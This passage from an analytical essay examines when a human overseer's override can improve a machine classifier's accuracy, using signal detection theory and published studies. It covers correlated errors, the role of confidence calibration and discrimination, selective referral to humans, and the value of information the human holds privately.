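The second term is what the overseer adds. At *r* = 0 it is *d*′_H², and the formula becomes the sum of squares from before. For the overseer and the 90% machine, it gives these results:

| Evidence correlation *r* | Resulting φ | Opportunity | Best possible accuracy | Gain over the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.7% | 93.1% | 3.1 points |
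| 0.3 | 0.14 | 5.9% | 90.9% | 0.9 points |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 4.4% | 90.1% | 0.1 points |
| 0.585 | 0.32 | 3.7% | 90.0% | none |

The gain in accuracy from adding an overseer falls much faster than the share of cases where the overseer is right and the machine is wrong. In the last row, that share is still 3.7%, but no rule for combining their evidence can beat the machine alone, because the overseer's impressions in those cases look just like the ones that lead to errors in other cases.

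The overseer adds nothing when *r* = *d*′_H/*d*′_M, which here is 1.5/2.56. This correlation arises if the overseer sees the machine's evidence with some extra noise. The noisy version may well be good enough to judge by on its own, but it adds no information to the original evidence.

If *r* is higher still, any positive weight on the overseer's evidence lowers accuracy. Suppose the machine's impression has a weight of 1 and the overseer's a weight of *w*. The sensitivity of the sum is

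(*d*′_M + *w*·*d*′_H)/√(1 + 2*rw* + *w*²)

As *w* rises from zero, sensitivity starts to change at a rate of *d*′_H − *r*·*d*′_M. Above the critical correlation, that rate is negative and sensitivity keeps falling as *w* grows. The ideal combination would give the overseer's impression a small negative weight, because it mostly shows which way the shared noise has pushed the machine. At *r* = 0.7, this would gain about 0.3 points. But it would mean treating an overseer's belief that an object is a target as slight evidence that it isn't, and nobody uses an override that way.

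When the machine gives only a label, the overseer can improve accuracy even less. The best possible gain is about 0.1 points at *r* = 0.3, compared with 1.2 at *r* = 0. Judged by the overseer's impression alone, the evidence against the label must be about 15 to 1 to justify an override at *r* = 0.3, instead of 9 to 1 at *r* = 0. An overseer who mistakes shared evidence for independent evidence and keeps the 9 to 1 threshold gains practically nothing.

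These results have a long history in the study of groups and forecasts. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources with jointly normal errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. By the formula above, two equally sensitive judges with *r* = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.33 independent judges. Sorkin and Dai (1994), in *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, derived equations for the best detection performance that a group, such as an overseer and a machine, can reach given its members' sensitivities and the correlation between them.

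*Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection* (Hays, 1995) tested the ideal-group model on eight people. They looked at displays of nine gauges and decided, alone or in groups of up to seven, which of two distributions the readings came from. In some conditions, the readings shown to different members had a correlation of 0.25. As the model predicts, group sensitivity rose with the number of members and fell when their readings were correlated. Pairs came fairly close to the ideal, while larger groups wasted more of their information. But all the members were human and could talk to each other, whereas an overseer given a classifier's label can't talk to the classifier.

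### How large a gap in accuracy the correlation allows

The condition *r* < *d*′_H/*d*′_M also means that the overseer's evidence is useful only if their sensitivity exceeds *r* times the machine's.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, derived an equivalent expression for people paired with image classifiers and estimated the correlations from data. In their experiment, 145 people made about 29,000 judgements of distorted photographs, choosing among 16 categories and rating their confidence. Five neural networks, of types that were then standard benchmarks, classified the same photographs. The estimated correlation was around 0.4 between a person's evidence and a network's, around 0.7 between two people's, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks'.

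If a machine is 90% accurate on a two-class task and its correlation with the overseer is 0.4, the overseer needs a *d*′ above 1.03, or about 70% accuracy, to make the machine more accurate. At a correlation of 0.7, as between two people, the overseer would need over 81% accuracy. These figures are only a guide, because the correlations were estimated from a 16-category task and from networks that are now old.

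Steyvers and colleagues define complementarity differently from Hemmer's team: a human–machine pair has to outperform both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. They found that pairs did this only within a fairly narrow band, where the human and the machine were similarly accurate. In their theory, reducing the human–machine correlation to zero widens the band, but a large enough gap in accuracy still rules complementarity out. A statistical model merged the two judgements in each pair, so the results show the accuracy those judgements could support, which a person with an override might not reach.

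An organisation has to know *r* and both sensitivities to use the formula. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider what a decision maker can guarantee with less knowledge. The decision maker estimates a quantity and can consult an AI. They know how their own estimates relate to the truth and to the AI's estimates, but they know only that the AI's estimates track the truth to at least some minimum degree.

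Byun and Wilder prove that if the person's and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, some rule using the AI's estimate is certain to reduce the expected squared error, as long as the AI's covariance with the truth is above a given minimum. The rule first removes the part of the AI's estimate that the person's estimate predicts, then gives the rest a cautious weight. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only if their covariance is smaller than that minimum multiplied by the share of the variance in the person's estimates that is noise. The more the two err together, the better the AI or the worse the person has to be for the guarantee to hold.

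The reason lies in the sign of the difference *d*′_H − *r*·*d*′_M. When *r* is zero or negative, the difference is positive for any overseer who is better than chance, so giving their evidence a small enough weight must help. When *r* is positive, the sign depends on how good the overseer is. Byun and Wilder's proof is about adding an AI to a person, but their model treats the two sources alike, so the reasoning should also apply to an organisation that knows its machine well and its overseers poorly.

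Negative correlation appears to be uncommon. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. With an ordinary prompt, the errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, and 0.22 on predicting the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The first figure probably overstates how similar the reasoning was. A forecast's error on a yes-or-no event includes the outcome itself, so two people who both stay near 50% will have highly correlated errors even if they reason differently. Several alternative prompts lowered the correlations, but only one, which asked for contrarian reasoning, made either of them negative. It changed the correlation on the survey experiments to −0.34, and the combined forecasts then had a squared error about 6% below that of the best forecast from the human estimates alone.

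### A threshold that does not hold up

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, propose a single cutoff for φ, which would be easier to apply than any of this. They claim that a human and an AI can together outperform the better of the two only if their error correlation is below the cutoff, and that above it no rule based on their answers and confidence can succeed.

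The published formula doesn't match the paper's description of it. For two parties with the same accuracy *a*, the formula reduces to *a*²/(1 − *a*), while the paper gives the threshold as approximately *a*. These are equal only at *a* = 0.5, where both parties are guessing. At 80% accuracy the formula gives 3.2, which rules nothing out because a correlation can't exceed 1, but the paper's explanation uses 0.8. According to the same explanation, nearly perfect parties need an error correlation close to zero, but a threshold of *a* would be close to 1 for them. A footnote limits the formula to accuracies near chance. That may account for the 3.2, but it means the formula doesn't support the paper's examples at 75% and 80%.

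The claim of impossibility also conflicts with the formula for correlated evidence, which uses the same equal-width bell curves. For two equally sensitive parties, the squared sensitivity of the pair is 2*d*′²/(1 + *r*). This exceeds *d*′² whenever *r* is below 1, so the pair can do better than either party alone. Guo and colleagues say that two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.80, probably can't improve by combining their judgements. The bell-curve calculation gives them a possible gain of about a quarter of a percentage point. For the 90% machine and the 77.3% overseer, the threshold formula gives 2.5. Correlations can't exceed 1, so the formula never rules out a gain for this pair, even though the possible gain disappears at about φ = 0.32.

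The paper also reports that, among 4,000 human–AI pairs, those below the threshold gained 4.2% on average and those above it gained 0.3%. This agrees with the general rule that there is less to gain when errors are correlated, but it is weak evidence for any particular cutoff. An organisation would do better to estimate *r* and the two sensitivities than to rely on a cutoff.

### Why errors coincide

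Human and machine errors can be correlated even when neither influences the other, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 80% of the images are clear and 20% are hazy. The machine is right on 97.5% of the clear images and 60% of the hazy ones, or 90% overall. The overseer is right on 84% of the clear images and 50% of the hazy ones, or about 77% overall. Within each kind of image, their errors are independent. Across all the images, both are wrong in 4.3% of cases instead of the 2.3% expected from their overall accuracies, and φ is 0.16. Hazy images account for 80% of the machine's errors, and on those images the overseer can only guess.

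Shared errors can also limit what a more accurate machine contributes. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had three copies of a language model infer the hidden intentions or abilities of a teammate they all observed. GPT-5.4-mini had an error rate of 32%, and the more accurate Claude Opus 5.5 had one of 11%. The chance that all three copies were wrong was 16% for GPT-5.4-mini and 9% for Claude Opus 5.5. If the copies had erred independently, it would have been 3.4% and 0.15%. The errors that remained with the more accurate model were mostly on cases that were difficult for every copy. Copies of one model are an extreme example, but Beaumaster and Schrater found a milder version of the pattern in people.

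Humans and machines don't always err on the same cases. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, compared three sets of human labels for small photographs with the output of thirteen machine classifiers. The machines were trained on human labels and were more accurate than the people, yet their mistakes were much more like each other's than like the humans'. This held when the researchers varied the training labels and the type of network.

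Liu and colleagues found that the overlap was uneven. When the machines had low confidence, their accuracy dropped steeply, but human accuracy hardly changed and was higher than the machines'. On images that people disagreed about or took a long time over, the machines also did poorly. The promising cases for an override are therefore those that are difficult only for the machine. An overseer who hesitates over an image has some reason to suspect that it was difficult for the machine too, but little reason to think they can do better.

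Sharing a sensor also raises *r*. If the overseer and the machine both see the same blurry frame, the blur affects both their impressions, and looking at the frame again doesn't remove it. In the worst case, the overseer's view is the blurred copy described above. Giving each a separate sensor with different faults would lower *r*, even if neither sensor was better than the original.

### Asking the human first

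An overseer who sees the machine's label before judging may copy it. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) models dependence between judges this way, with one judge copying another on some fraction of cases and deciding independently on the rest. If the overseer copies the label on 30% of cases, the catch rate, the false override rate and the gain all fall by 30%. With a bare label and independent evidence, the gain would drop from 1.2 points to about 0.8. Copying alone can't make the gain negative, because it leaves the ratio *h*/*f* unchanged. Shared hard cases are worse, because they lower the catch rate without lowering the false override rate as much.

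Recording the human's verdict before revealing the label prevents this copying. It also lets an organisation measure φ, which it can't do from verdicts that the label may have influenced.

The hybrid confirmation tree is a procedure that keeps the judgements separate. A human and a machine each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, a second human decides. The machine's label is therefore reversed only when two people have separately contradicted it. If the people have the same accuracy *b* and all errors are independent, then

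*h* = *b*² and *f* = (1 − *b*)²

With two overseers who are each right 77.3% of the time, the tree corrects 60 of the machine's 100 errors and wrongly overturns 46 of its 900 correct labels, which raises accuracy from 90% to 91.3%. One overseer's verdict is evidence of only 3.4 to 1, short of the 9 to 1 needed to overrule the machine, but two independent verdicts together provide 11.6 to 1. This requires a second opinion on 28% of cases.

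Real judgements are not that independent. *The hybrid confirmation tree* applies the procedure to six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasting. The procedure was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six datasets. In five of them, people's decisions were more correlated with each other's than with the machine's, so the second verdict was worth less than the first.

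In the ten datasets from *Beyond AI advice*, pooled earlier to estimate *h* and *f*, Berger and colleagues found the tree 4.45 points more accurate than people who received the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of cases, but when the AI was wrong and the first person right, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer in only 47%. The tiebreakers hadn't seen the AI's answer, so they can't have been deferring to it. More likely, the cases that misled the AI also misled many people.

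At these rates, the tree corrects about 61 of the AI's errors in every 1,000 cases and changes about 61 of its correct answers to wrong ones. It is therefore about as accurate as the AI alone, at 77%, and more accurate than people who received advice, estimated earlier at roughly 73.5%. Keeping the judgements separate seems to avoid most of the loss from poor overrides, but on average it doesn't improve on the AI's accuracy.

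The 4.45 points also reflect more than the order of events, because the tree brings in a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. That second person may matter a good deal, since people who had disagreed with the AI seldom switched to its answer even when it was right. An organisation that asks its overseers to judge first should therefore consider having someone else settle their disagreements with the AI.

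## Does the overseer need well-calibrated confidence?

An overseer who judges a case before seeing the machine's label has a verdict and some degree of confidence in it. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time. The rule that the overseer must be more than 90% sure to overrule it works only if the overseer is right about 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

An overseer's confidence can be judged on its calibration and its discrimination. Overseers are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that 80% of their "80% sure" judgements are correct. Discrimination is the degree to which their confidence is higher on correct judgements than on wrong ones. Psychologists usually call this metacognitive sensitivity. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) reviews ways of measuring it with signal detection theory. A common measure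 is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen correct judgement was made with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing correct judgements from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

The review *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* gives the example of someone who correctly believes they remembered 75% of a set of face-name pairs. That person is calibrated, even if they have no idea which answers were right.

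### Two overseers who are right 77% of the time

Suppose an overseer is right on 77% of cases and says "77%" every time. Their confidence is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. Like an overseer who gives only a verdict, they never have grounds to overrule a machine that is right on 90% of cases. If their errors and the machine's are independent, a label they disagree with still has a 73% chance of being right, compared with 97% for one they agree with. Their opinion is therefore quite useful for identifying doubtful labels, but it doesn't justify reversing them.

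A more selective overseer could have the same 77% overall accuracy and perfect calibration, but be 98% sure on a fifth of cases and 72% sure on the rest. This overseer reverses labels only in the 98% group, which contains 200 of every 1,000 cases. If errors are independent, the machine gets 180 of those right and 20 wrong. On average, the overseer corrects 19.6 of the wrong labels and spoils 3.6 of the right ones, so accuracy rises by 1.6 points to 91.6%.

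When the overseer and the machine disagree in this group, the overseer is right only 84% of the time, rather than 98%, because the machine's disagreement is evidence that the overseer has made a mistake. But 84% is well over half, so the overrides still improve accuracy.

The selective overseer's AUC is only about 0.62. Another perfectly calibrated overseer could have the same AUC by being 85% sure on 52% of cases and 68% sure on the rest, but would never have grounds to override. Discriminating well on average doesn't help unless the overseer is more than 90% sure on some cases.

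Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove more generally that consulting the human has no value for the decision if nothing they might report would change which action is best, even if their reports are well calibrated and informative. Whether a report can change the best action also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly accepting a label were three times as bad as wrongly reversing it, a 27% chance of error would be enough to justify a reversal. The overseer who always says "77%" would then become useful, even though they know no more than before.

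Shah and colleagues illustrated this with 500 chest X-rays, five radiologists and an image classifier. Across 25 combinations of radiologist and medical condition, adding the radiologist's reading substantially improved the classifier's probability estimates on average. But when a false positive counted five times as much as a miss, the readings had no estimated decision value in 18 of the 25 combinations. The study treated the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the truth, which may make each radiologist look more informative than they were. That would affect the size of the improvement more than the difference in results between error weightings, since the readings were the same throughout.

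### When "98%" means 85%

Where the overseer is sure, their verdict always replaces the machine's, so the change in accuracy is again the difference between the two, now scaled by how common those cases are:

gain = (share of cases where the overseer is sure) × (overseer's accuracy there − machine's accuracy there)

The selective overseer raises accuracy by 0.2 × (0.98 − 0.90), or 1.6 points. If the overseer follows the same policy and still feels 98% sure, but is right only 85% of the time, the change is 0.2 × (0.85 − 0.90), a loss of 1.0 point. In 1,000 cases, this overseer corrects 17 labels and spoils 27.

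The overseer doesn't need well-calibrated confidence, although overconfidence can clearly reduce accuracy. They only need to know whether their chance of being right is above or below 90%. An overseer who says "99.9%" when they are right 98% of the time is miscalibrated but makes the same overrides as before. Even one who says "98%" when they are right 91% of the time still adds 0.2 points. Underconfidence, like setting the bar for overriding too high, only forfeits the gain.

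An organisation can also calibrate its overseers' confidence for them. If it records confidence along with verdicts, it may find that "fairly sure" from one overseer means 98% and "certain" from another means 85%, and set a different threshold for each. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, point out that calibration can often be corrected afterwards in this way, whereas discrimination is much harder to change. If an overseer reports 77% confidence in every judgement, for example, no correction to that number will show which judgements were right.

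The alternative is to calibrate the overseer's self-confidence. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried three ways of calibrating people's self-confidence, then built calibration into AI-assisted decisions and found both benefits and limitations.

### What calibrated predictions can guarantee

The gain formula depends on the machine's accuracy on the cases where the overseer is sure, which the overseer can't learn from their own record. Assuming independence made this accuracy 90%, but cases that are easy for the overseer may be easy for the machine too. If the machine gets 99% of them right, an overseer who is right on 98% and reverses every label they disagree with lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, even with perfect calibration and good discrimination.

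*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) shows how general this problem is. In its setting, two or more parties each give a calibrated probability that a case belongs to the positive class, and a fixed rule turns those probabilities into a single label. The paper calls a rule "reliable" if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party, whatever the cases are like. This is a very weak requirement, since a rule can meet it without being more accurate than any of the parties.

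The theorem is that every reliable rule always follows the same party, except possibly when another party is certain, meaning that it gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (When the favoured party gives a probability of exactly 50%, the rule must always give the same answer, but this doesn't affect accuracy.) So if a rule sometimes sides with the human and sometimes with the machine when neither is certain, it must do worse than both on some possible stream of cases.

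To prove this, Peng and colleagues build the bad stream. For each party, they take a combination of probabilities at which the rule's answer differs from that party's, and choose the true labels so that the rule is wrong there. They then add other cases, in the numbers needed to keep every party calibrated, on which the rule cannot make up for those errors. Together, these cases form a stream on which the rule does worse than every party.

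The construction is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the rule is to reverse the machine's label only if the human is at least 98% sure that it is wrong, and consider 638 objects:

| Objects | Machine's probability of a target | Human's probability of a target | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 targets | 90% | 2% | "Not a target", wrong |
| 1 non-target | 90% | 0% | "Not a target", right |
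| 441 non-targets | 0% | 2% | "Not a target", right |
| 18 non-targets | 90% | 28% | "Target", wrong |
| 162 targets | 90% | 100% | "Target", right |
| 7 targets | 100% | 28% | "Target", right |

The machine and the human are both perfectly calibrated. The machine gives 190 objects a 90% chance of being targets, and 171 of them are. Of the 450 objects the human gives a 2% chance, 9 are targets, as are 7 of the 25 given a 28% chance. Working alone, the machine makes 19 errors and the human makes 16. The override rule makes 27 errors, and following whichever party is more confident leads to the same 27.

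In the top row, the human's "98% sure it's not a target" is accurate over all 450 objects but wrong on all 9 where the machine gives a 90% chance of a target. Calibration is about how often a party is right on average at a given level of confidence. The human overrides the machine only when the two disagree, and calibration doesn't measure how often the human is right in those cases.

Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of extra knowledge under which the result no longer holds. One is independence, which is why majority votes of independent jurors work and why the selective overseer could count on a gain. The other is data on how the parties' predictions relate to each other and to the true answers, such as a log of past overrides with the true answers. Nobody can decree that a human and a machine err independently, so in most organisations collecting this data is the realistic option.

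A calibrated party who is completely certain can also be followed without losing the guarantee, because that party is right whatever anyone else thinks. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one party make the decisions and the other correct only obvious errors, as automated systems do with line calls in tennis. But a human overseer is hardly ever entitled to complete certainty, and 98% certainty isn't enough to keep the guarantee.

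The theorem is about the worst case, not how often calibrated overseers make things worse, and the stream in the table is contrived. The theorem also applies only to fixed rules, two classes and plain accuracy. Tossing a coin to decide whom to follow isn't a fixed rule, and its expected accuracy is never lower than the worse party's. If the aim is a probability with a low squared error instead of a label, averaging the parties' probabilities is reliable too.

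### Calibrating the machine's confidence

The same gap appears when the machine reports its own confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, consider a decision maker who never becomes less inclined to say "yes" when both their own confidence in "yes" and the machine's go up, which seems a minimal requirement of rationality. They prove that in some situations every such decision maker falls short of the best possible result, even though the machine is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence tracks the truth.

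This can happen because the machine's confidence is right on average across all the person's states of mind, but may be wrong within some of them. When the person is doubtful, higher machine confidence could even go with a lower chance of "yes". The remedy is to calibrate the machine separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. This is enough to produce the alignment that made the right cutoffs easier to learn in the authors' later work. It requires data on both the person and the machine, as Peng and colleagues' result would suggest.

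In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested this with 703 people playing a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards players saw.

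When their original guess was not the best one, players ended on the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the two well-aligned groups than in the poorly aligned group. But the groups also saw differently biased samples of cards, so alignment may not explain all of the difference. A fourth group gives a cleaner comparison because its cards were chosen like those in the poorly aligned group, but the AI's confidence was recalibrated to players' own confidence. The improvement over the poorly aligned group was about 2 percentage points, with strong evidence for it only among players whose original guess was already the best one.

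Improving only the classifier's calibration can even make the combined predictions less accurate. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged human labels for distorted photographs with an image classifier's probabilities, using a formula that assumes independent errors. The merged predictions were most accurate when the classifier's confidence was off by 22 percentage points on average. This is probably because the human and the classifier saw the same picture, so the formula counted their shared evidence twice and the classifier's miscalibration partly compensated. In a simulation where the human used only patient data that the classifier lacked, the best-calibrated classifier gave the best results.

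### How much discrimination is worth

Li and Steyvers isolated the effect of discrimination in an experiment in another 2025 paper, *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*. Each of 110 people completed 100 trials. In each trial, they watched a three-second animation of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then revise their own before learning the correct answer. Each person was randomly assigned one of five AIs. Four were right 66% of the time and differed only in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The fifth was right only 55% of the time but had nearly perfect discrimination.

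| AI accuracy | AUC of the AI's confidence | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People were about as accurate as the AI when it was uninformative, but beat it by 12 points when it was highly discriminating, even though the two AIs were equally accurate. Across the four equally accurate AIs, a higher AUC clearly increased the chance of a correct final answer (a regression coefficient of 1.62 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.24). The margin over the better of the person and the AI also grew by about 0.2 points for each 0.01 increase in AUC.

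People were also more likely to reach a correct final answer with the AI that was right only 55% of the time than with the three 66% AIs that had lower AUCs. The odds of a correct final answer with those three were 0.49, 0.56 and 0.74 times the odds with the 55% AI, in order of increasing AUC. A less accurate AI can therefore help people more if they can tell when it is wrong.

Participants didn't use the information perfectly. They reached 78% with the 66% AI, while someone who always knew whether the AI was right could have reached about 84% if errors were independent. Still, they did well for people with half an hour's practice. The feedback after every trial, which many real overseers don't get, probably helped.

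This experiment varied the AI's confidence, but an overseer's decision to override also depends on their own. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity* examines the overseer's confidence by reusing the data on distorted photographs from which Steyvers and colleagues had estimated correlations. Li and Steyvers formed 4,000 human–AI pairs and replaced each party's stated confidence with its actual accuracy at that confidence level. A statistical rule then chose the answer of whichever party had the higher accuracy. Pairs were more accurate when the person's confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones, after controlling for the person's accuracy and the AI's. The coefficient was 0.06, close to the 0.07 for the same ability in the AI. If the regression used the raw scales, pair accuracy rose by about 0.6 percentage points for each extra 0.1 of AUC.

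The effect is modest but fairly precise, with a standard error of 0.006. Since the rule had already corrected everyone's calibration, the remaining differences come from discrimination. The correction seems to have used the same images as the test, which would slightly inflate the results for all the pairs. Real overseers also have to do the conversion in their heads.

### Letting the machine choose the cases

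An overseer with an override looks at every case and decides when to step in. Under selective referral, the machine labels most cases itself and refers only those where the human is likely to do better. Researchers call the methods for training such systems "learning to defer". A component called a router estimates the probability that the human would be right, using only the information available to the machine. The most accurate policy is to refer a case when that probability is higher than the probability that the machine's best label is right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) and Nalisnick and colleagues both describe this policy.

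Suppose a router could recognise the fifth of cases on which the selective overseer is 98% accurate. The machine would keep 800 of every 1,000 cases and get 720 right, and the overseer would take the other 200 and get 196 right. Accuracy would be 91.6%, the same as with overrides, but the overseer would look at only a fifth of the cases. The overseer also wouldn't have to report any confidence, because the router would select which cases the overseer handles.

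But suppose the router has no information that distinguishes those cases. Its best estimate of the overseer's accuracy is then 77% on every case. This estimate is perfectly calibrated but, like that of the overseer who always says "77%", it never varies. Because it is always below 90%, the machine never refers a case and accuracy stays at 90%.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a calibrated router achieves the lowest possible error only if it groups cases finely enough to separate exactly those the human should decide from the rest. The more specialised the human's expertise, the finer the groups have to be. A router that could capture that expertise in full detail would have learned much of what the human knows, and the human might no longer be needed.

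If the human relies on information that the system cannot observe, a router without that information cannot be as accurate as one that has it, unless the information never changes whether the human or the classifier is the better judge. Calibrating the router to the human's private information would close the gap, but Nalisnick and colleagues object that a system with access to this information could also give it to the classifier. They suggest collecting it only for cases near the boundary between referring and not referring. The router's estimates will also go out of date if the human's accuracy changes over time.

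Referral is also limited because either the machine or the human decides each case. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four classes is correct. The machine sees one fact and the human sees the other, so each can narrow the answer to two classes and is right half the time. No referral policy based on the machine's fact does better than 50%. The paper proposes asking the human for the missing fact and feeding it to a second model, on the cases where this is expected to help most.

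An overseer who sees the machine's label could also solve this task. Each label is compatible with only one value of the machine's fact, so the overseer can work out what the machine saw, combine it with their own fact and choose the right class every time. This doesn't require well-calibrated confidence, but the overseer has to look at every case and know how the machine arrives at its labels.

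## What can the human know that the machine does not?

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl described a case in which a person should clearly overrule a formula. The formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. If such predictions are right 90% of the time, the override rule requires contrary evidence stronger than 9 to 1. The broken leg is easily strong enough, since very few people go to the cinema just after breaking a leg.

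The observer might be much worse than the formula at predicting who goes to the cinema on ordinary evenings and still be right to overrule it on this one, because they have private information. This means evidence about the case that the human has and the machine does not.

### Different facts or different skills

Hemmer and colleagues call this kind of advantage information asymmetry. They distinguish it from capability asymmetry, where the human and the AI have the same information but process it differently. A radiologist has an information advantage over an AI reading an X-ray if they have spoken to the patient, and a capability advantage if they notice something in the same X-ray that the AI misses. The machine can also have either advantage. A driver-assistance system, for example, has an information advantage when it uses data from a laser sensor that the driver never sees.

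They tested each kind in an online experiment. In both, people gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then settled on a final one. The first experiment was about house prices. An AI estimated them from the street, the city, the size and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Of the 101 participants, 53 saw the same data as the AI and 48 also saw a photograph of the house. Everyone valued 15 houses, with these average errors:

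| | Without the photograph | With the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person adjusting the AI's estimate | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Even when they could see the photograph, people working alone were about $37,000 further from the true price than the AI. But when they adjusted the AI's estimates, they reduced its average error by about $15,000, or 9%. Without the photograph, they reduced it by only about $3,000, which could easily be due to chance.

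Hemmer's team also calculated how much the AI's error would fall if somebody always picked the better of the two first estimates. With the photograph, this potential reduction rose from about $43,000 to $62,000, and people achieved 45% of it instead of 34%. On average, the extra information did not lead them to trust the AI too little. People were adjusting a number rather than reversing a label, so the effect sizes don't carry over directly to classifiers.

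The second experiment varied capability by having 144 people classify 15 distorted photographs with one of two AIs, each of which was wrong on 4 of the 15. The researchers trained one AI in the ordinary way. They trained the other, the complementary AI, partly on human answers to make it better at images that people found hard. People alone were wrong about 30% of the time in both groups. Their final answers were wrong 24.7% of the time with the ordinary AI and 14.6% of the time with the complementary one. On average, people's first answers were right on 93% of the images the complementary AI got wrong, compared with 24% of those the ordinary AI got wrong.

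The researchers chose the 15 images so that the two AIs would be equally accurate but make mistakes on different images. Over all the test images, the complementary AI was wrong 33.8% of the time and the ordinary one 26.7%. The experiment therefore shows how much a difference in capability can help when accuracy is equal, but an organisation that trained an AI this way might have to give up some of the AI's accuracy to get that difference.

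### What the human's information is worth

The value of the human's information, given the machine's, is a difference between two best cases:

value of the human's information = best accuracy with both − best accuracy with the machine's information alone

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the reverse of this, the value that an AI adds to what a person already knows. Neither value can be negative, because a decision maker can always ignore extra information, but actual results can still get worse. For squared error and some related measures, the paper proves that the actual improvement equals the value of the added information minus a penalty for using it badly, for example by counting shared evidence twice.

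Letting a human override the machine can't raise accuracy if the machine has all the information the human has and uses it optimally. Such a machine always chooses the more probable label given all the evidence. Suppose the human reverses the label whenever they form a certain impression, such as "that looks like a bus". The cases that produce this impression differ in their details, but in each one the machine's label is at least as likely to be right as wrong. The same is therefore true across all of them, so reversing the label every time can't raise accuracy. This holds for any impression, even if the human working alone would be right 80% of the time.

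Real classifiers don't use their data optimally, so a person looking at the same image may be able to improve on their predictions. That advantage comes from capability, and a better classifier could remove it without new data. But a better classifier still couldn't detect a broken leg that nobody has recorded, because no amount of training on the recorded data will reveal it.

Private information, like the readings of Shah and colleagues' radiologists, is useful only if it changes some decisions. If the formula already predicts that the man will stay at home, knowing that his leg is broken makes the prediction more certain but no more accurate.

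Information doesn't have to be useful by itself. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that one person in 1,000 has. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, so a flag from either is 70 times as likely for an ill person as for a healthy one. The odds of illness start at 1 to 999. One flag raises them to 70 to 999, a probability of only 6.5%. If the two flags are independent given the patient's true condition, a second flag raises the odds to 4,900 to 999, a probability of 83.1%.

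Suppose that treatment makes sense only if the disease is more likely than not. Then neither the doctor's flag nor the AI's is enough on its own to justify treating anyone, so each is useful only in combination with the other. Among a million people, treating nobody leaves 1,000 ill people untreated. Treating those with both flags reaches 490 of them but also treats about 100 healthy people, so the number of errors falls from 1,000 to about 610. If the doctor and the AI had both based their flags on the same X-ray, the second flag would have added much less.

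### A rare report

The private facts that matter may turn up in only a few cases. Suppose a machine labels 10,000 objects with 95% accuracy, and for 200 of them the overseer receives a report from somebody close enough to see what the object is. These reports are right 99% of the time. The overseer follows the report on those 200 objects and the machine on all the others. The gain depends on how well the machine does on the 200:

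| Machine's accuracy on the 200 objects | Machine's errors there | Errors after following the reports | Gain in accuracy | Share of the machine's 500 errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 2 | 0.78 points | 15.6% |
| 95% | 10 | 2 | 0.08 points | 1.6% |

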